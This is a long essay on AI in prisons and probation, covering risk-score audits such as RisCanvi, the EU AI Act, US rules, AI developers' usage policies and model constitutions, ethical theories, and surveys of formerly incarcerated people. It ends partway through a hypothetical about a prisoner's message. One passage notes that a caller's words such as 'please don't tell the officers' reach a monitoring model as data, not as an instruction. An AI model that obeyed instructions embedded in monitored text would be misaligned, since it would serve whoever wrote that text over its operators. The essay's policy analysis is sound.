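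In the UK, people can claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of data protection law, including the use of inaccurate data. They have to show that the error caused the harm, which can be difficult. If a parole panel gave five reasons for refusing release and only one relied on the error, it may well have refused release for the other four. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn that when an AI system contributes to a harmful decision, developers, data providers, policymakers and front-line staff may each have only part of the responsibility. An institution could avoid much of the uncertainty about who is responsible by naming one person for each system who must answer requests for correction, has the power to change the entry and must notify everyone who received a copy.

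## Laws, audits and suppliers' own rules

Any outside check on a prison's software depends on what triggers it, what the reviewer can see and what the reviewer can stop. People usually sue only after the harm has happened. AI laws are meant to work earlier, and the European Union has the most detailed one.

### The EU AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned software that predicts, "based solely on" profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means using a computer to judge someone from personal data. The ban exempts software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

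The EU's AI Act would prohibit a program that rated people by their neighbourhood and a personality test, but probably not a score that an officer combines with her own assessment of someone's record. A formula like England's OGRS, which uses only age, sex and criminal record, is harder to classify. The Act doesn't apply in England, but EU countries could use a similar formula. A prison that relied on one would have to argue that old convictions count as verifiable facts linked to a crime, or that its staff don't decide on the score alone.

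Reoffending scores that the EU AI Act does not ban are "high-risk" systems, which it allows under conditions. The Act counts carrying out criminal penalties as law enforcement, so it covers prisons and probation services. The supplier must check its data, test accuracy, keep logs and design the system so that a person can overrule it. The institution must assess the effect on people's rights before using it. Someone affected by a decision can ask what part the system played. Anyone can complain to a national regulator, which can inspect the documents and order the system to be changed or withdrawn.

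These powers are strong on paper, but suppliers certify their own compliance for most reoffending scores, so no outsider has to examine the software before a prison uses it. Law enforcement entries in the EU register of high-risk systems are in a section closed to the public, so a person in custody may not know there is anything to complain about. Each country also decides whether its regulator can fine a public body.

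Some of the Act's bans don't protect prisoners. The Act allows police to use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow circumstances, but this limit doesn't apply in prisons because they aren't public places. The Act also bans software that infers emotions from faces or voices in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses. This ban covers prison officers, because the prison is their workplace, but not prisoners. The Act classes such software as high-risk when it is used on prisoners, but doesn't ban it.

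The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and moved the date for reoffending scores to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, explains that the technical standards and the bodies that certify systems weren't ready. The lack of standards is a fair reason for delay, since suppliers can't easily show that they meet unfinished standards. The lack of certifying bodies is a weaker reason for scores that suppliers certify themselves. The existing bans still apply.

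Systems already on the market may have longer to comply. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a grace period for them. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk duties don't apply to these systems until someone significantly changes their design, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030. This gives a prison service a reason to leave an outdated scoring system alone, because a thorough redesign could bring the duties forward by more than two years.

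### The Council of Europe's recommendation

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has 46 member countries, including the UK. In October 2024 its Committee of Ministers adopted a recommendation on AI in prisons and probation, CM/Rec(2024)5. It asks services to use AI only where necessary and proportionate, make its workings explainable, guard against discrimination and give people a way to have a human review decisions. It also asks that technology support staff rather than replace them.

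The 2024 recommendation isn't binding, however, so ignoring it is legal. No inspector enforces it and nobody can bring a claim under it. But the European Prison Rules are also only a recommendation, and the European Court of Human Rights often refers to them when it judges prison conditions. A lawyer challenging a risk score could ask a court to use the 2024 text in the same way.

### Rules in the United States

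The United States has no general law like the AI Act. For federal agencies, including the Bureau of Prisons and ICE, the main rules are in a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 (M-25-21). It gave agencies a year to test their "high-impact" AI, assess its effects, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies are supposed to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

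Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. A risk score that determines who is released early should qualify. An agency could argue that software that flags phone calls doesn't, because a flag only directs an investigator to the recording. Each agency judges whether its own software qualifies, and a person in custody can't enforce the memorandum in court.

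The First Step Act is a better model for overseeing one tool, the federal risk score PATTERN. It requires the Justice Department to review PATTERN every year and publish the results. One of those reviews found that the tool's errors differed across racial groups. Because the reviews are scheduled, they don't depend on someone in custody noticing a problem first.

State prisons and local jails, which hold most people in custody, follow state law. Virginia has one of the few AI laws that mention parole and probation directly. Since July 2025 it has required a human decision maker in every decision on detention, sentencing, parole or supervision, and it lets people challenge an AI tool's recommendation as far as other law permits. The Louisiana rule that cancelled Calvin Alexander's parole hearing would be hard to reconcile with a law like this. But an official who signs whatever the software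 recommends would probably meet Virginia's requirement for a human decision maker.

Under a 2019 Idaho law, the public can inspect the data and records used to build or validate a pretrial risk tool. A defendant can also see how his own score was calculated, and the developer can't use trade secrecy to stop him. Eric Loomis had no such right when he challenged his COMPAS score in Wisconsin. California requires agencies to validate their pretrial tools regularly and publish information about them. Both laws cover only decisions before trial, so neither would help someone seeking parole.

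Illinois has one of the country's strictest biometric privacy laws, which normally requires a company to get written consent before it collects a voiceprint. But the law exempts contractors working for state or local government, and a jail's phone company may well argue that it qualifies.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law to override them. The order said the draft should not override states' rules for their own purchase and use of AI. State rules on prisons' use of AI therefore look safer than state rules for private companies.

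### Public records and closed data

The UK government requires its departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. The record should explain what the tool does, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. The requirement is government policy rather than an act of Parliament, and a department can start using a tool before publishing its record.

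The Ministry of Justice's one-year review of its AI plans describes 14 projects. The ministry considers that four need no record, and it lists records for eight of the other ten as in progress. Those eight include Justice Transcribe, which thousands of probation officers already use, and the tool that matches tags with reported crimes. They also include the online probation check-ins, which already have a record, so the list may be somewhat out of date.

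Another of the eight is Fred, a chatbot that tells people on probation about their appointments, unpaid work and licence conditions. The ministry is piloting it in London, Norfolk and North Kent and reports very positive early feedback. If Fred gave someone the wrong curfew time, they could break a condition of release by following it. A published record would be the obvious place to explain how the ministry tests for such mistakes.

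A public record of the Violence in Prisons Estimator appeared about six years after all prisons got access to the tool in 2019. Publishing such records became compulsory only in 2024, which explains much of the delay. A department can also complete every field of a record without giving outsiders anything to check, as the missing results of the Estimator's bias tests show.

Freedom of information requests can reveal what a department hasn't chosen to publish. Computer Weekly's *UK MoJ crime prediction algorithms raise serious concerns* describes documents that Statewatch obtained this way. They showed that the OASys database held more than seven million risk scores. They also included an agreement with Greater Manchester Police for the research on predicting serious violence. The planned data sharing covered mental health, addiction, self-harm, disability and the age at which someone was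 first a victim of crime. The ministry said it had used data only on people with at least one conviction. Freedom of information requests can embarrass the people running a project, but they can't stop it. Anyone can make a request, but the department has to release only information that it already holds and has no legal ground to withhold.

Testing a risk score properly requires individual records, but the ministry has refused to give outside researchers the records behind OASys, citing data protection. An assessment can describe someone's addictions, health and family, and removing the name may not hide their identity. This risk justifies controlling access, but not refusing it. The ministry already gives researchers access to a large dataset on criminal justice outcomes through a programme called Data First. Outside researchers can help find errors in records. The Prison Reform Trust,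 which is using the dataset, found that prisons often record basic facts wrongly, such as the type of sentence someone is serving.

Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, found no evidence of any independent evaluation of OASys. Its developers co-wrote much of the published research, which is still worth considering because it includes unflattering results. But Kent and colleagues also describe an independent evaluation of a tool that police use to manage people convicted of sexual offences. That evaluation found inconsistent assessments and other failures that internal monitoring had missed.

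### The audit of RisCanvi

Catalonia, which runs its own prisons, has used a risk assessment system called RisCanvi since 2009. It estimates five risks: self-harm, violence in prison, breaking the conditions of a sentence (for example by not returning from leave), any reoffending and violent reoffending. A short screening version uses ten factors and gives a low or high rating. The full version uses 43 and adds a medium rating. Judges deciding on parole see the result in a report.

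An official at the Catalan justice department told AlgorithmWatch that nobody outside had audited RisCanvi in its first eleven years (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). The department later commissioned an audit from Dribia Data Research, a Barcelona company. However, the company's report, *Informe Tiresias* (2024), lists an external review in 2017.

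Dribia obtained 220,672 assessments of 44,605 people, made between 2010 and 2021, and records of incidents in prison. Its file on reoffending was much smaller and covered people released in 2015, whom researchers had followed until 2020. It also received the source code, which isn't public.

The auditors first rebuilt all ten algorithms, two for each risk, from the documentation, and the results nearly always matched the real ratings. But in the screening for broken sentence conditions, the documents gave a threshold of 3.20 while the working code used 0.97, a discrepancy that only someone with the code could have found.

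Some of the formulas were very simple. To screen for violence in prison, the software adds 3 points for a history of violence, 3 for bad behaviour in prison, 3 for a drug or alcohol problem and 2 for lack of money. It then subtracts 3 if the person has been convicted. The threshold for high risk is 5. A convicted man with a violent past and no money scores 2, which is low. A man awaiting trial with the same two facts scores 5 and reaches the threshold, but he would score 3 if he weren't poor. Experts chose these weights in 2010, and the software still used them at the time of the audit.

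The auditors then compared ratings with what people later did. For the three risks recorded in prison files, they checked whether an incident followed within six months. The table gives their results for the full version, counting only a high rating as a prediction of the event. The figures in the last column are rough calculations from the audit's error rates and each event's overall frequency. They are probably too low for some risks, because riskier people are more likely to get the full assessment.

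| Risk | AUC | Cases not rated high | Others wrongly rated high | High ratings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.80 | 51% | 12% | about 6% |
| Violence in prison | 0.75 | 44% | 21% | about 28% |
| Breaking sentence conditions | 0.64 | 56% | 24% | about 1% |
| Any reoffending | 0.65 | 81% | 6% | about 55% |
| Violent reoffending | 0.68 | 72% | 10% | about 17% |

The screening version was even worse at predicting broken sentence conditions, and none of the people who went on to break them had been given a high rating. In the full version, about 99 in 100 high ratings were wrong. This is partly because someone who isn't allowed out can't fail to return, so a high rating that leads staff to refuse leave will look wrong even if it was right. Even so, a high rating is a very weak basis for refusing anyone a weekend with his family.

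Dribia found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version. The screening version underestimated the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and people under 30, which could leave them without help. The auditors classified people only as Spanish or foreign, so they couldn't have detected worse treatment of a particular foreign or ethnic group.

They also found that the code had no documentation and that any change depended on one consultant at an outside supplier. They recommended publishing the code and anonymised data, reporting on accuracy and bias at least every six months, and replacing the formulas with machine learning or at least reviewing the thresholds. Their replacement model would have wrongly rated 20 to 50 percent fewer people as high-risk while catching as many real cases. That is a large gain, but an auditor who proposes a replacement has some incentive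 to find fault with the original, so someone else should test the new model before the department adopts it.

The department gave the audit its most favorable reading, telling Ara (*A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*, 2025) that it had found a "robust predictive capacity" comparable to that of similar tools abroad. Government sources put RisCanvi's success rate at 75 to 80 percent. The comparison with other tools is fair, and Dribia made it too, but the success rate is misleading. It resembles the AUCs for self-harm and violence in prison, but an AUC isn't the share of ratings that are right, and the AUCs for reoffending were under 0.70. The department said it was recalibrating the tool and hoped to finish in 2025. It is unclear whether it did.

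Ara also reported that of 7,302 people involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, 79 percent had no valid assessment at the time. Some had only just arrived, and others had an assessment more than six months old. An audit of the formulas would miss this problem, and better formulas would have made no difference in these cases.

### An audit without permission

Eticas, a company that audits algorithms, examined RisCanvi without the department's help. It interviewed prisoners, lawyers and psychologists and used public data on about 3,600 people released in 2015. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* concludes that the tool is neither reliable nor fair. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led the tool's design, objected that the algorithm had changed substantially since 2015 (Desmarais, 2024, *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*). He was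 partly right. The department had added the reoffending formula and revised another, but the formula for violent reoffending still used its 2010 weights.

Dribia had the code and far more data, so its figures are much better evidence of RisCanvi's accuracy. Eticas's interviews are better evidence of how people use the tool, which Dribia hardly examined. Eticas reports that prisoners often didn't know their rating or how to challenge it, and that many professionals didn't fully understand how the tool worked. Staff changed its result in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

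That last figure matters for the AI Act, which relies heavily on human oversight. In *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, Martínez Cristóbal (2026) argues that such oversight fails in practice because an official who overrules the software has to justify it and takes the blame if something goes wrong, while one who follows it can blame the software. The argument about incentives is convincing, but it rests on documents and other people's research, not on observing staff decisions. A low rate of changes to the ratings could also mean that staff usually agree with them. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the Catalan tool, found it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than they tend to be.

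Eticas also says that RisCanvi doesn't meet the AI Act's requirements for transparency and oversight. Those requirements don't apply yet, and some of the tool may fall outside them. Dribia doesn't count the three formulas with weights chosen by experts as AI, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. If that exclusion covers these formulas, the Act wouldn't apply to the prediction of violent reoffending, which uses one of them. It would still apply to the prediction of any reoffending, which uses weights learned from data.

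An audit gives critics figures to cite even when it leads to no immediate change. The national prison service, which covers most of the rest of Spain, uses a risk table for temporary release that has changed once since it was designed in the early 1990s. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) reports that the table was based on a sample of nearly 1,500 people, only 62 of them women. The table's predictions were right between 53 and 70 percent of the time, depending on the risk level.

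An institution that can't afford to keep testing a risk score probably can't use it safely, and the cost of regular checks sometimes leads institutions to stop using a system. According to Kent and colleagues, Durham police in England stopped using a risk tool called HART in 2021, apparently because of the resources needed to keep updating it to meet ethical and legal standards.

### What AI developers forbid

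Many companies that sell software to prisons build it on models from a few large developers, whose usage policies also limit how it can be used. These policies are contract terms that the developers often revise. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling", which closely follows the EU's ban. It also forbids automating high-stakes decisions in law enforcement and migration without human review. A parole board could therefore use a model to help assess someone, as long as it had other evidence and a person reviewed the result.

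Anthropic's policy of September 2025 is stricter. It forbids using its models to make criminal justice decisions, including "determining eligibility for parole or sentencing", even if a person reviews the output. It also forbids tracking people's location, emotional state or communications without their consent, including through facial recognition and predictive policing. It allows back-office and some analytical work for law enforcement. Summarising a parole dossier falls somewhere between the forbidden and allowed uses, because a summary that leaves out a man's completed courses could determine the outcome of his case even though the model makes no formal decision.

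Google likewise forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent. This rule may offer little protection on prison calls, because a phone company could argue that callers who stay on the line after the recorded warning have consented to the analysis as well as the recording.

Amazon's limit is narrower. Since 2020, the company has suspended police use of Rekognition's face comparison in criminal investigations. The suspension doesn't cover the probation check-in app in England and Wales, because confirming someone's identity isn't a criminal investigation.

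Anthropic has said that it may adjust the restrictions in its public policy when it contracts with selected government agencies, if it judges the safeguards adequate. Outsiders usually can't see these contracts, so they can't assume that the public policy applies to a particular agency.

A prison phone company could break one of these policies by sending call transcripts to a commercial model and asking it to rate how dangerous each caller is. The developer might notice if it monitored the requests, but a request to summarise a conversation and pick out worrying remarks looks much like ordinary office work. The developer might never see the text if the phone company used the model through another firm's cloud service, and would not see it if the company ran a downloadable model on its own computers.

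A developer that did find out could close the phone company's account, but the ratings would stay in people's files. The callers have no contract with the developer and probably don't know which model the company uses. They would depend on an employee, a journalist or a court order to find out.

The Ministry of Justice is a direct customer of OpenAI and was the first UK government department to pilot ChatGPT's enterprise version. It classes ChatGPT as a general productivity tool that needs no transparency record. If a probation officer pasted in a case file and asked whether the person was likely to reoffend, the best evidence would be in the ministry's own logs, if it keeps any and someone checks them. Suppliers' systems are harder to check from outside. If a prison named the underlying model in its public contract, a defence lawyer or reporter could at least look up which uses the developer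 forbids.

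## Whose interests these systems should serve

When the people involved want different things from an AI system used in custody, it could serve the interests of the elected government, the public, the person in custody or everyone it affects. Some people think nobody should build such systems for custody at all. Laws forbid some uses, and an audit can show whether a permitted system works, but neither settles whose interests the system should serve.

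### The institution's lawful purposes

A prison carries out laws that an elected government passed, so perhaps its software should simply help it do that. An officer isn't allowed to release someone early because she disagrees with the sentence, and it isn't obvious why an engineer at a phone company should be freer to act on his own views about punishment.

Some recent work takes a similar view of AI in general. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues for a "law-first" approach to alignment and contrasts it with the older picture of law as an outside umpire. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, also look to legal rules and methods for guidance on how AI systems should behave. Law has a practical advantage in a prison because much of it already exists and it binds the officers and the supplier as well as the people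 in custody.

One objection is that the people most affected by these laws have little say in making them, because most can't vote. The law also leaves much unsettled. No legislature decided that a county jail's software should be used to listen for complaints about officers. If the sheriff turns that feature on, the software serves the sheriff's interests, and that is hardly a purpose set by law.

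Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, offer a good reply to the point about voting. People often accept controversial decisions by officials nobody elected, such as those who run public health agencies. Schuster and Kilov suggest that such decisions are acceptable if elected bodies oversee the officials indirectly and the officials can give reasonable justifications, which people can use to contest the decisions.

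Louisiana's parole bar passes the first of these tests because the legislature voted for it. It does badly on the second because Calvin Alexander learned that his score had barred him from parole but had no hearing at which to dispute it. An undisclosed call-monitoring model in a county jail might fail both. Appealing to lawful purposes is therefore a reasonable answer, but it supports far fewer systems than institutions run.

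### Public safety

Software that flags phone calls should serve the man whom a timely warning would save from a stabbing, and the officer who would have to break up the fight, at least as much as the man whose call it flags. People who write about AI ethics give the first two less attention than they deserve. An answer based on public safety gives their interests full weight.

A calculation that counts everyone's interests has to include the harm to the person held. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a particular crime or spend a particular time in jail. The answers implied that even short stays do grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that detention before trial is worthwhile only for people with an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify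 them. Answers like these could be used to estimate the harms in the threshold formula. Someone who thinks convicted people deserve some of the harm of prison would give it less weight after a conviction, but giving it no weight would be hard to justify.

A deeper objection is that adding up harms allows many small benefits to outweigh a very large loss to one person. For example, keeping a harmless old man in prison might slightly reassure a million people. Supporters of this approach can reply that the law should protect certain rights first and count harms only within those limits. That answers the objection, but the rights then determine much of what the law allows, and they need a justification other than public safety.

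Victims do not all want the harshest option. In *Crime Survivors Speak* (2016), a US survey commissioned by the Alliance for Safety and Justice, which campaigns for less imprisonment, victims preferred rehabilitation to punishment by about two to one. Comparable surveys that ask victims or prison officers about AI are hard to find.

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 US adults online and asked each to judge one of four situations, assigned at random. In the prison situation, an estimate of the risk of reoffending led to a longer or shorter sentence. About 46 percent of people found it acceptable for a human to make that assessment, and 33 percent found it acceptable for software. For job applications, the figures were 76 and 44 percent. So people were wary of software that affects sentences, but they were also much less comfortable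 with a human making the assessment than they were for job applications.

Members of minority groups were less accepting of automated sentencing than other people. This difference only just reached statistical significance and was one of several such comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

In a survey that made participants choose between accuracy and equal treatment, 80 percent of those given the prison scenario favoured accuracy. It would be misleading for a supplier to quote this as public support for scores that are biased but accurate. The survey's example of bias was software that favoured brunettes, and people might answer very differently about race. The unbiased option also came with highly incorrect results. The sample was better educated than the national population, and the questions concerned sentencing, so the results are weak evidence of what people think about monitoring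 phone calls.

### The person in custody

In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a county had no constitutional duty to protect a boy from his violent father, because the boy was living at home. By contrast, the Court said, when the state holds a person so that he can't look after himself, it must take some responsibility for his safety and general well-being. European human rights law imposes a similar duty. In *Keenan v. United Kingdom* (2001), which concerned a suicide in an English prison, the European Court of Human Rights held that if authorities know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to a prisoner's life, they must do what they reasonably can to prevent it.

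The Prison Reform Trust told a parliamentary committee that the government's plans for AI in prisons could affect the right to life and the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment. Monitoring may strengthen a prison's duty to protect the people it holds, because a prison that uses software to read every message can't easily argue that it had no way of knowing what one of them contained.

American law gives institutions a weaker incentive to do this. Under *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a prison official is liable for failing to protect someone only if he actually knew of a substantial risk and disregarded it. If a system flags a suicide risk and nobody reads the flag, it may be hard to prove that any official knew of the risk.

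Prison doctors show that an institution can pay for a service that puts the person in custody first. The United Nations' Nelson Mandela Rules hold these doctors to the same ethical standards as doctors outside and require them to keep medical information confidential unless doing so would create a real and imminent threat to the patient or others. A supplier could build software under similar rules, at least for health and suicide risk.

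A prisoner who threatens a witness by phone wants the call to go unnoticed, and software that served only him would ignore it. Supporters of a duty of care can reply that it means protecting people's interests, not doing whatever they want, and that the prison owes the same duty to his cellmate. That reply covers violence inside the prison but not threats to the witness, who isn't in custody, so a duty of care can't be the whole answer.

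A prison can also use its duty of care as an excuse for unlimited surveillance, since cameras in cells, wristbands and software that reads every letter could all save a life at some point. That duty also includes treating people decently, which is a partial safeguard. If people in prison hide their distress because of how staff respond to it, the system is failing to provide the care used to justify it. A prison can check for this by asking them.

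### Everyone affected

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. To apply it, you consider how a principle would affect each person and compare the strongest objection to it with the strongest objection to each alternative, without adding objections together. In Scanlon's example, a technician is trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon argues that the station should interrupt it, however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as the technician's.

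Several disputes about custody look fairly simple under this test. A mother can reasonably reject a rule that lets a phone company build products from her calls to her son, because the company's only objection to a ban would be lost income. Alexander could reject a rule that denied him a hearing to save a parole board an hour or two.

The test's implications for release are much less clear. Someone a released prisoner might attack has a very serious complaint, but only a small chance of being attacked. If that complaint counts in full however small the chance, a board could hardly release anyone. If it is weighted by the chance of attack, the prisoner's certain loss of several years will often be the stronger complaint. Contractualists disagree about which approach is right, and a theory that leaves this open can't be used to set a threshold for a risk score.

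In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applies related ideas to AI. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral differences, rather than to identify the true morality. In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling criticise two common goals for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They object that neither gives enough weight to the need to justify a system to the people it affects, and they propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process.

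Prisons illustrate the criticism well. The user of a call monitor is the investigator, and the system can follow his intentions and be helpful and honest to him while the caller never learns it exists. Gabriel's *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that some uses of AI must support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off, who on most measures include people in custody. Gabriel also co-wrote the paper by Kolt and colleagues, so fairness to everyone and respect for the law needn't conflict.

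Levine, Franklin and colleagues, in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2026), with Gabriel among them, express a version of this mathematically. They suggest measuring how good an arrangement is by multiplying the gains of everyone it affects:

mutual benefit = gain of person 1 × gain of person 2 × … × gain of person N

Each gain is the difference between what a person gets under the arrangement and what he would get without one. Because the gains are multiplied, an arrangement that leaves one person with almost no gain scores badly, even if others gain a lot.

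Custody is a problem for this formula because the institution controls what a person gets if he refuses. Suppose a caller and an institution can divide 10 units of value from a monitored phone service, and the institution gets 2 units if they don't agree. The formula gives each side what it would get without an agreement, plus half of what the agreement adds.

| If the caller refuses | Value of refusing | Caller's share | Institution's share |
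|---|---|---|---|
| He uses another phone company | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| He has no phone | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| He has no phone and moves to a harsher wing | −4 | 2 | 8 |

Under the formula, an institution gets better terms by treating people worse when they refuse. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that depend on coercion, so a prison couldn't use the formula this way. It would have to start from a baseline it doesn't control, such as the terms a free customer could get. Scanlon's version avoids the problem because it compares people's objections and ignores their bargaining power.

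Critics say "reasonable" is too open to interpretation. A bereaved mother and the man who killed her son may each find the other's demands unreasonable, and an engineer who tries to imagine what they would agree on will probably arrive at something close to his own opinion. Schuster and Kilov would put less effort into involving people in AI training and more into making AI accountable to the people it affects.

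Levine and colleagues treat actual negotiation among the people affected as closest to the ideal, and mention citizens' assemblies as an example. Before signing a contract for one of these systems, a state could ask a panel of officers, victims, relatives and people released from prison to agree on what the software may look for. Even if they failed to agree, the state would learn which features nobody outside the security department would accept.

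Another objection, that people who broke society's rules have lost any right to help set them, doesn't apply to prisoners' families or to the many people in American jails who are awaiting trial. Even for someone who has been convicted, a sentence takes away particular freedoms for a particular time. It doesn't remove the person's grounds for complaint if a carelessly calculated score adds five years.

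### No one

In *Are Prisons Obsolete?* (2003), Angela Davis argues for gradually replacing prisons with better schools, health care, drug treatment and other responses to harm. Someone who agrees has a reason to oppose AI in custody even if it works perfectly, because good software makes prisons cheaper to run and easier to justify, and makes it possible to supervise more people at home.

*Examining Solidarity Against AI-Enabled Surveillance* (McErlean, Sum and colleagues, 2025) reports informal conversations with abolitionist and restorative justice organisations in Philadelphia. People there objected to "spending money on technology we know is racist" and to an "illusion of freedom while you are actually being watched". The paper describes early work and gives few details of these conversations. Most of its findings concern technology that employers and justice agencies both use, such as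 Veriato, which monitors employees' productivity and has also been used to monitor people on parole. Eiger and colleagues recommend many improvements to prison technology, but they too think reducing the number of people under this kind of surveillance would do more good.

The evidence on whether technology expands custody is mixed. Most of the men in the English burglary project would have been free without a tag, which supports the abolitionists, but in Buenos Aires tags replaced prison.

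The best objection to refusing to build these systems is that someone in custody may collapse in his cell tonight, and denying him an alarm won't close the prison. Many abolitionists would reply that they support changes that help people inside without giving the institution more power over them. By that test, they could support free phone calls but not a database of voiceprints, and they could accept a pulse sensor if staff could use its data only in emergencies. The test is useful even to someone who thinks prisons are necessary, because it separates products that are often sold together.

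A more limited position is to keep prisons but ban any AI there until someone independent has tested it. Judging by the evidence on call monitoring, this would rule out most of the call monitoring products that suppliers now sell.

### What people who have been in prison want

*How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole* (Savage, Nava and colleagues, 2026) is based on a paper survey of ten open questions, sent by post to people who had been through parole in California. Thirty-one men replied. They had served a median of 17 years, and 22 were Hispanic. The researchers found them through organisations that help people after release, and then through the men's own contacts. One of the researchers had spent more than 25 years in California's prisons.

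The men had received so little official guidance that they prepared by reading transcripts of other people's hearings. Some compiled profiles of individual commissioners, including their pet peeves. Several felt that stereotypes left them no safe way to present themselves, because they could seem manipulative if they were educated and unchanged if they weren't.

They mostly wanted technology to help them through this process. Their ideas included an app to collect certificates, practice questions, an online forum for mock hearings, a list of employers who hire people with convictions, and explanations in Spanish for their families. One man wanted AI to sort his record under the parole board's criteria and show when he met them. Another thought that a commissioner who disagreed with the AI would have to "clearly articulate why".

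That last idea is close to a parole score, but it would put pressure on the board to explain a refusal, whereas Louisiana's score prevents a release. A board could easily use such a tool against people by refusing anyone the tool rated unready. Savage and colleagues see a related danger, that if AI teaches everyone to speak the board's language, the board will come to expect it. They suggest making browser add-ons for relatives, partly because these wouldn't need a prison's approval.

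Savage and colleagues emphasize that the men wanted to navigate the system and didn't imagine technology for dismantling it. But the survey asked what could help people prepare for parole, so practical answers were to be expected and are weak evidence against the abolitionist view.

Eiger and colleagues held four focus groups and five individual interviews with 17 people in the Seattle area. Participants described rules that seemed arbitrary. Two men could send the same image, and one copy would arrive that day while the other was rejected. A woman's short message asking her husband to call came back marked as obscene. Asked about privacy, one man said, "You give consent by being there." Another participant was still afraid to search the internet after release, in case it wasn't allowed.

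Staff rather than AI seem to have made many of the decisions to block messages, and participants often couldn't tell whether a person or a fault had stopped a message. Eiger and colleagues recommend that prisons tell people whether and why a message was blocked, publish an assessment of each system's effects, and invite public comments before choosing a supplier.

Neither study included anyone who was in prison at the time. One advantage is that released people can criticise a prison without risking their privileges or their next hearing. But everyone in the California study had won release, so it left out the people whom the board keeps refusing, who may see less point in learning to please commissioners. It also included no women and nobody under 39. Few participants in either study are likely to have had their calls analysed by language models. Neither study can be taken to represent the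 views of a man in his first week in jail, someone in the middle of a psychotic episode or an asylum seeker who speaks no English.

Samples this small can reveal a need that designers had missed, but they can't show how many people share it. Surveying people in prison is possible, with care. The prisons inspectorate in England and Wales already gives prisoners a confidential survey when it inspects, and could add a few questions about monitoring and risk scores.

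### What developers ask of their models

Large AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, separate from the usage policies that tell customers what they may do. Anthropic published its current one, a constitution for its model Claude, on 21 January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the *Model Spec* the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

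Anthropic's constitution names three "principals" whose instructions its model acts on: Anthropic, the operators who build products with the model, and the end users. It also asks the model to care about people who aren't principals. If the model negotiates for someone, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

If a prison phone company used this model to read call transcripts, the company would be the operator, the investigator would be the user, and the caller would be neither. His words would reach the model as a document, so if he said "please don't tell the officers", the model should treat that as information about him and not as an instruction. The model wouldn't be acting on his behalf, but it should still give some weight to his welfare and privacy.

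Whether someone counts as a user matters most when they are in danger. Under the model's constitution, an operator can't stop the model from giving a user basic safety information when a life is at risk. This protects a suicidal man who types to a chatbot. If he writes to his sister and the same model reads the message for a prison, he isn't a user, and the protection doesn't clearly apply.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar gap. It commits the company to protecting people's privacy "in their interactions with AI", which leaves out a man in jail whose call to his mother is monitored by AI, because he is interacting with her and not with the AI. OpenAI also rules out the use of its models for mass surveillance. It is debatable whether that covers software that reads every call from a jail, since the jail would say that the monitoring is lawful and limited to the people it holds.

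These documents also apply only to the developers' own models, and Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. Securus trained its own model on Texas prison calls, and equivalent documents from prison phone companies are hard to find. An institution could put one in the contract, naming the caller as someone whose interests the software must protect and stating what the software must do if his life seems to be at risk.

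### A message about self-harm and a smuggled phone

Suppose a man in an English prison sends his sister a message through the approved service: "Can't do this any more. Sorry for everything. I'll ring later on the other phone, I want to hear the kids." A language model processes the message and detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm. It also detects a sign that he has a smuggled phone, and having one in prison is a criminal offence.

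The system could be wrong about both, since he might be sick of his job in the kitchen and "the other phone" might be the one on the next landing. But self-harm is common enough in prison to justify taking the first seriously. Prisons in England and Wales recorded 76,365 self-harm incidents in the year to June 2024, or 876 for every 1,000 prisoners, according to figures cited by the Prison Reform Trust.

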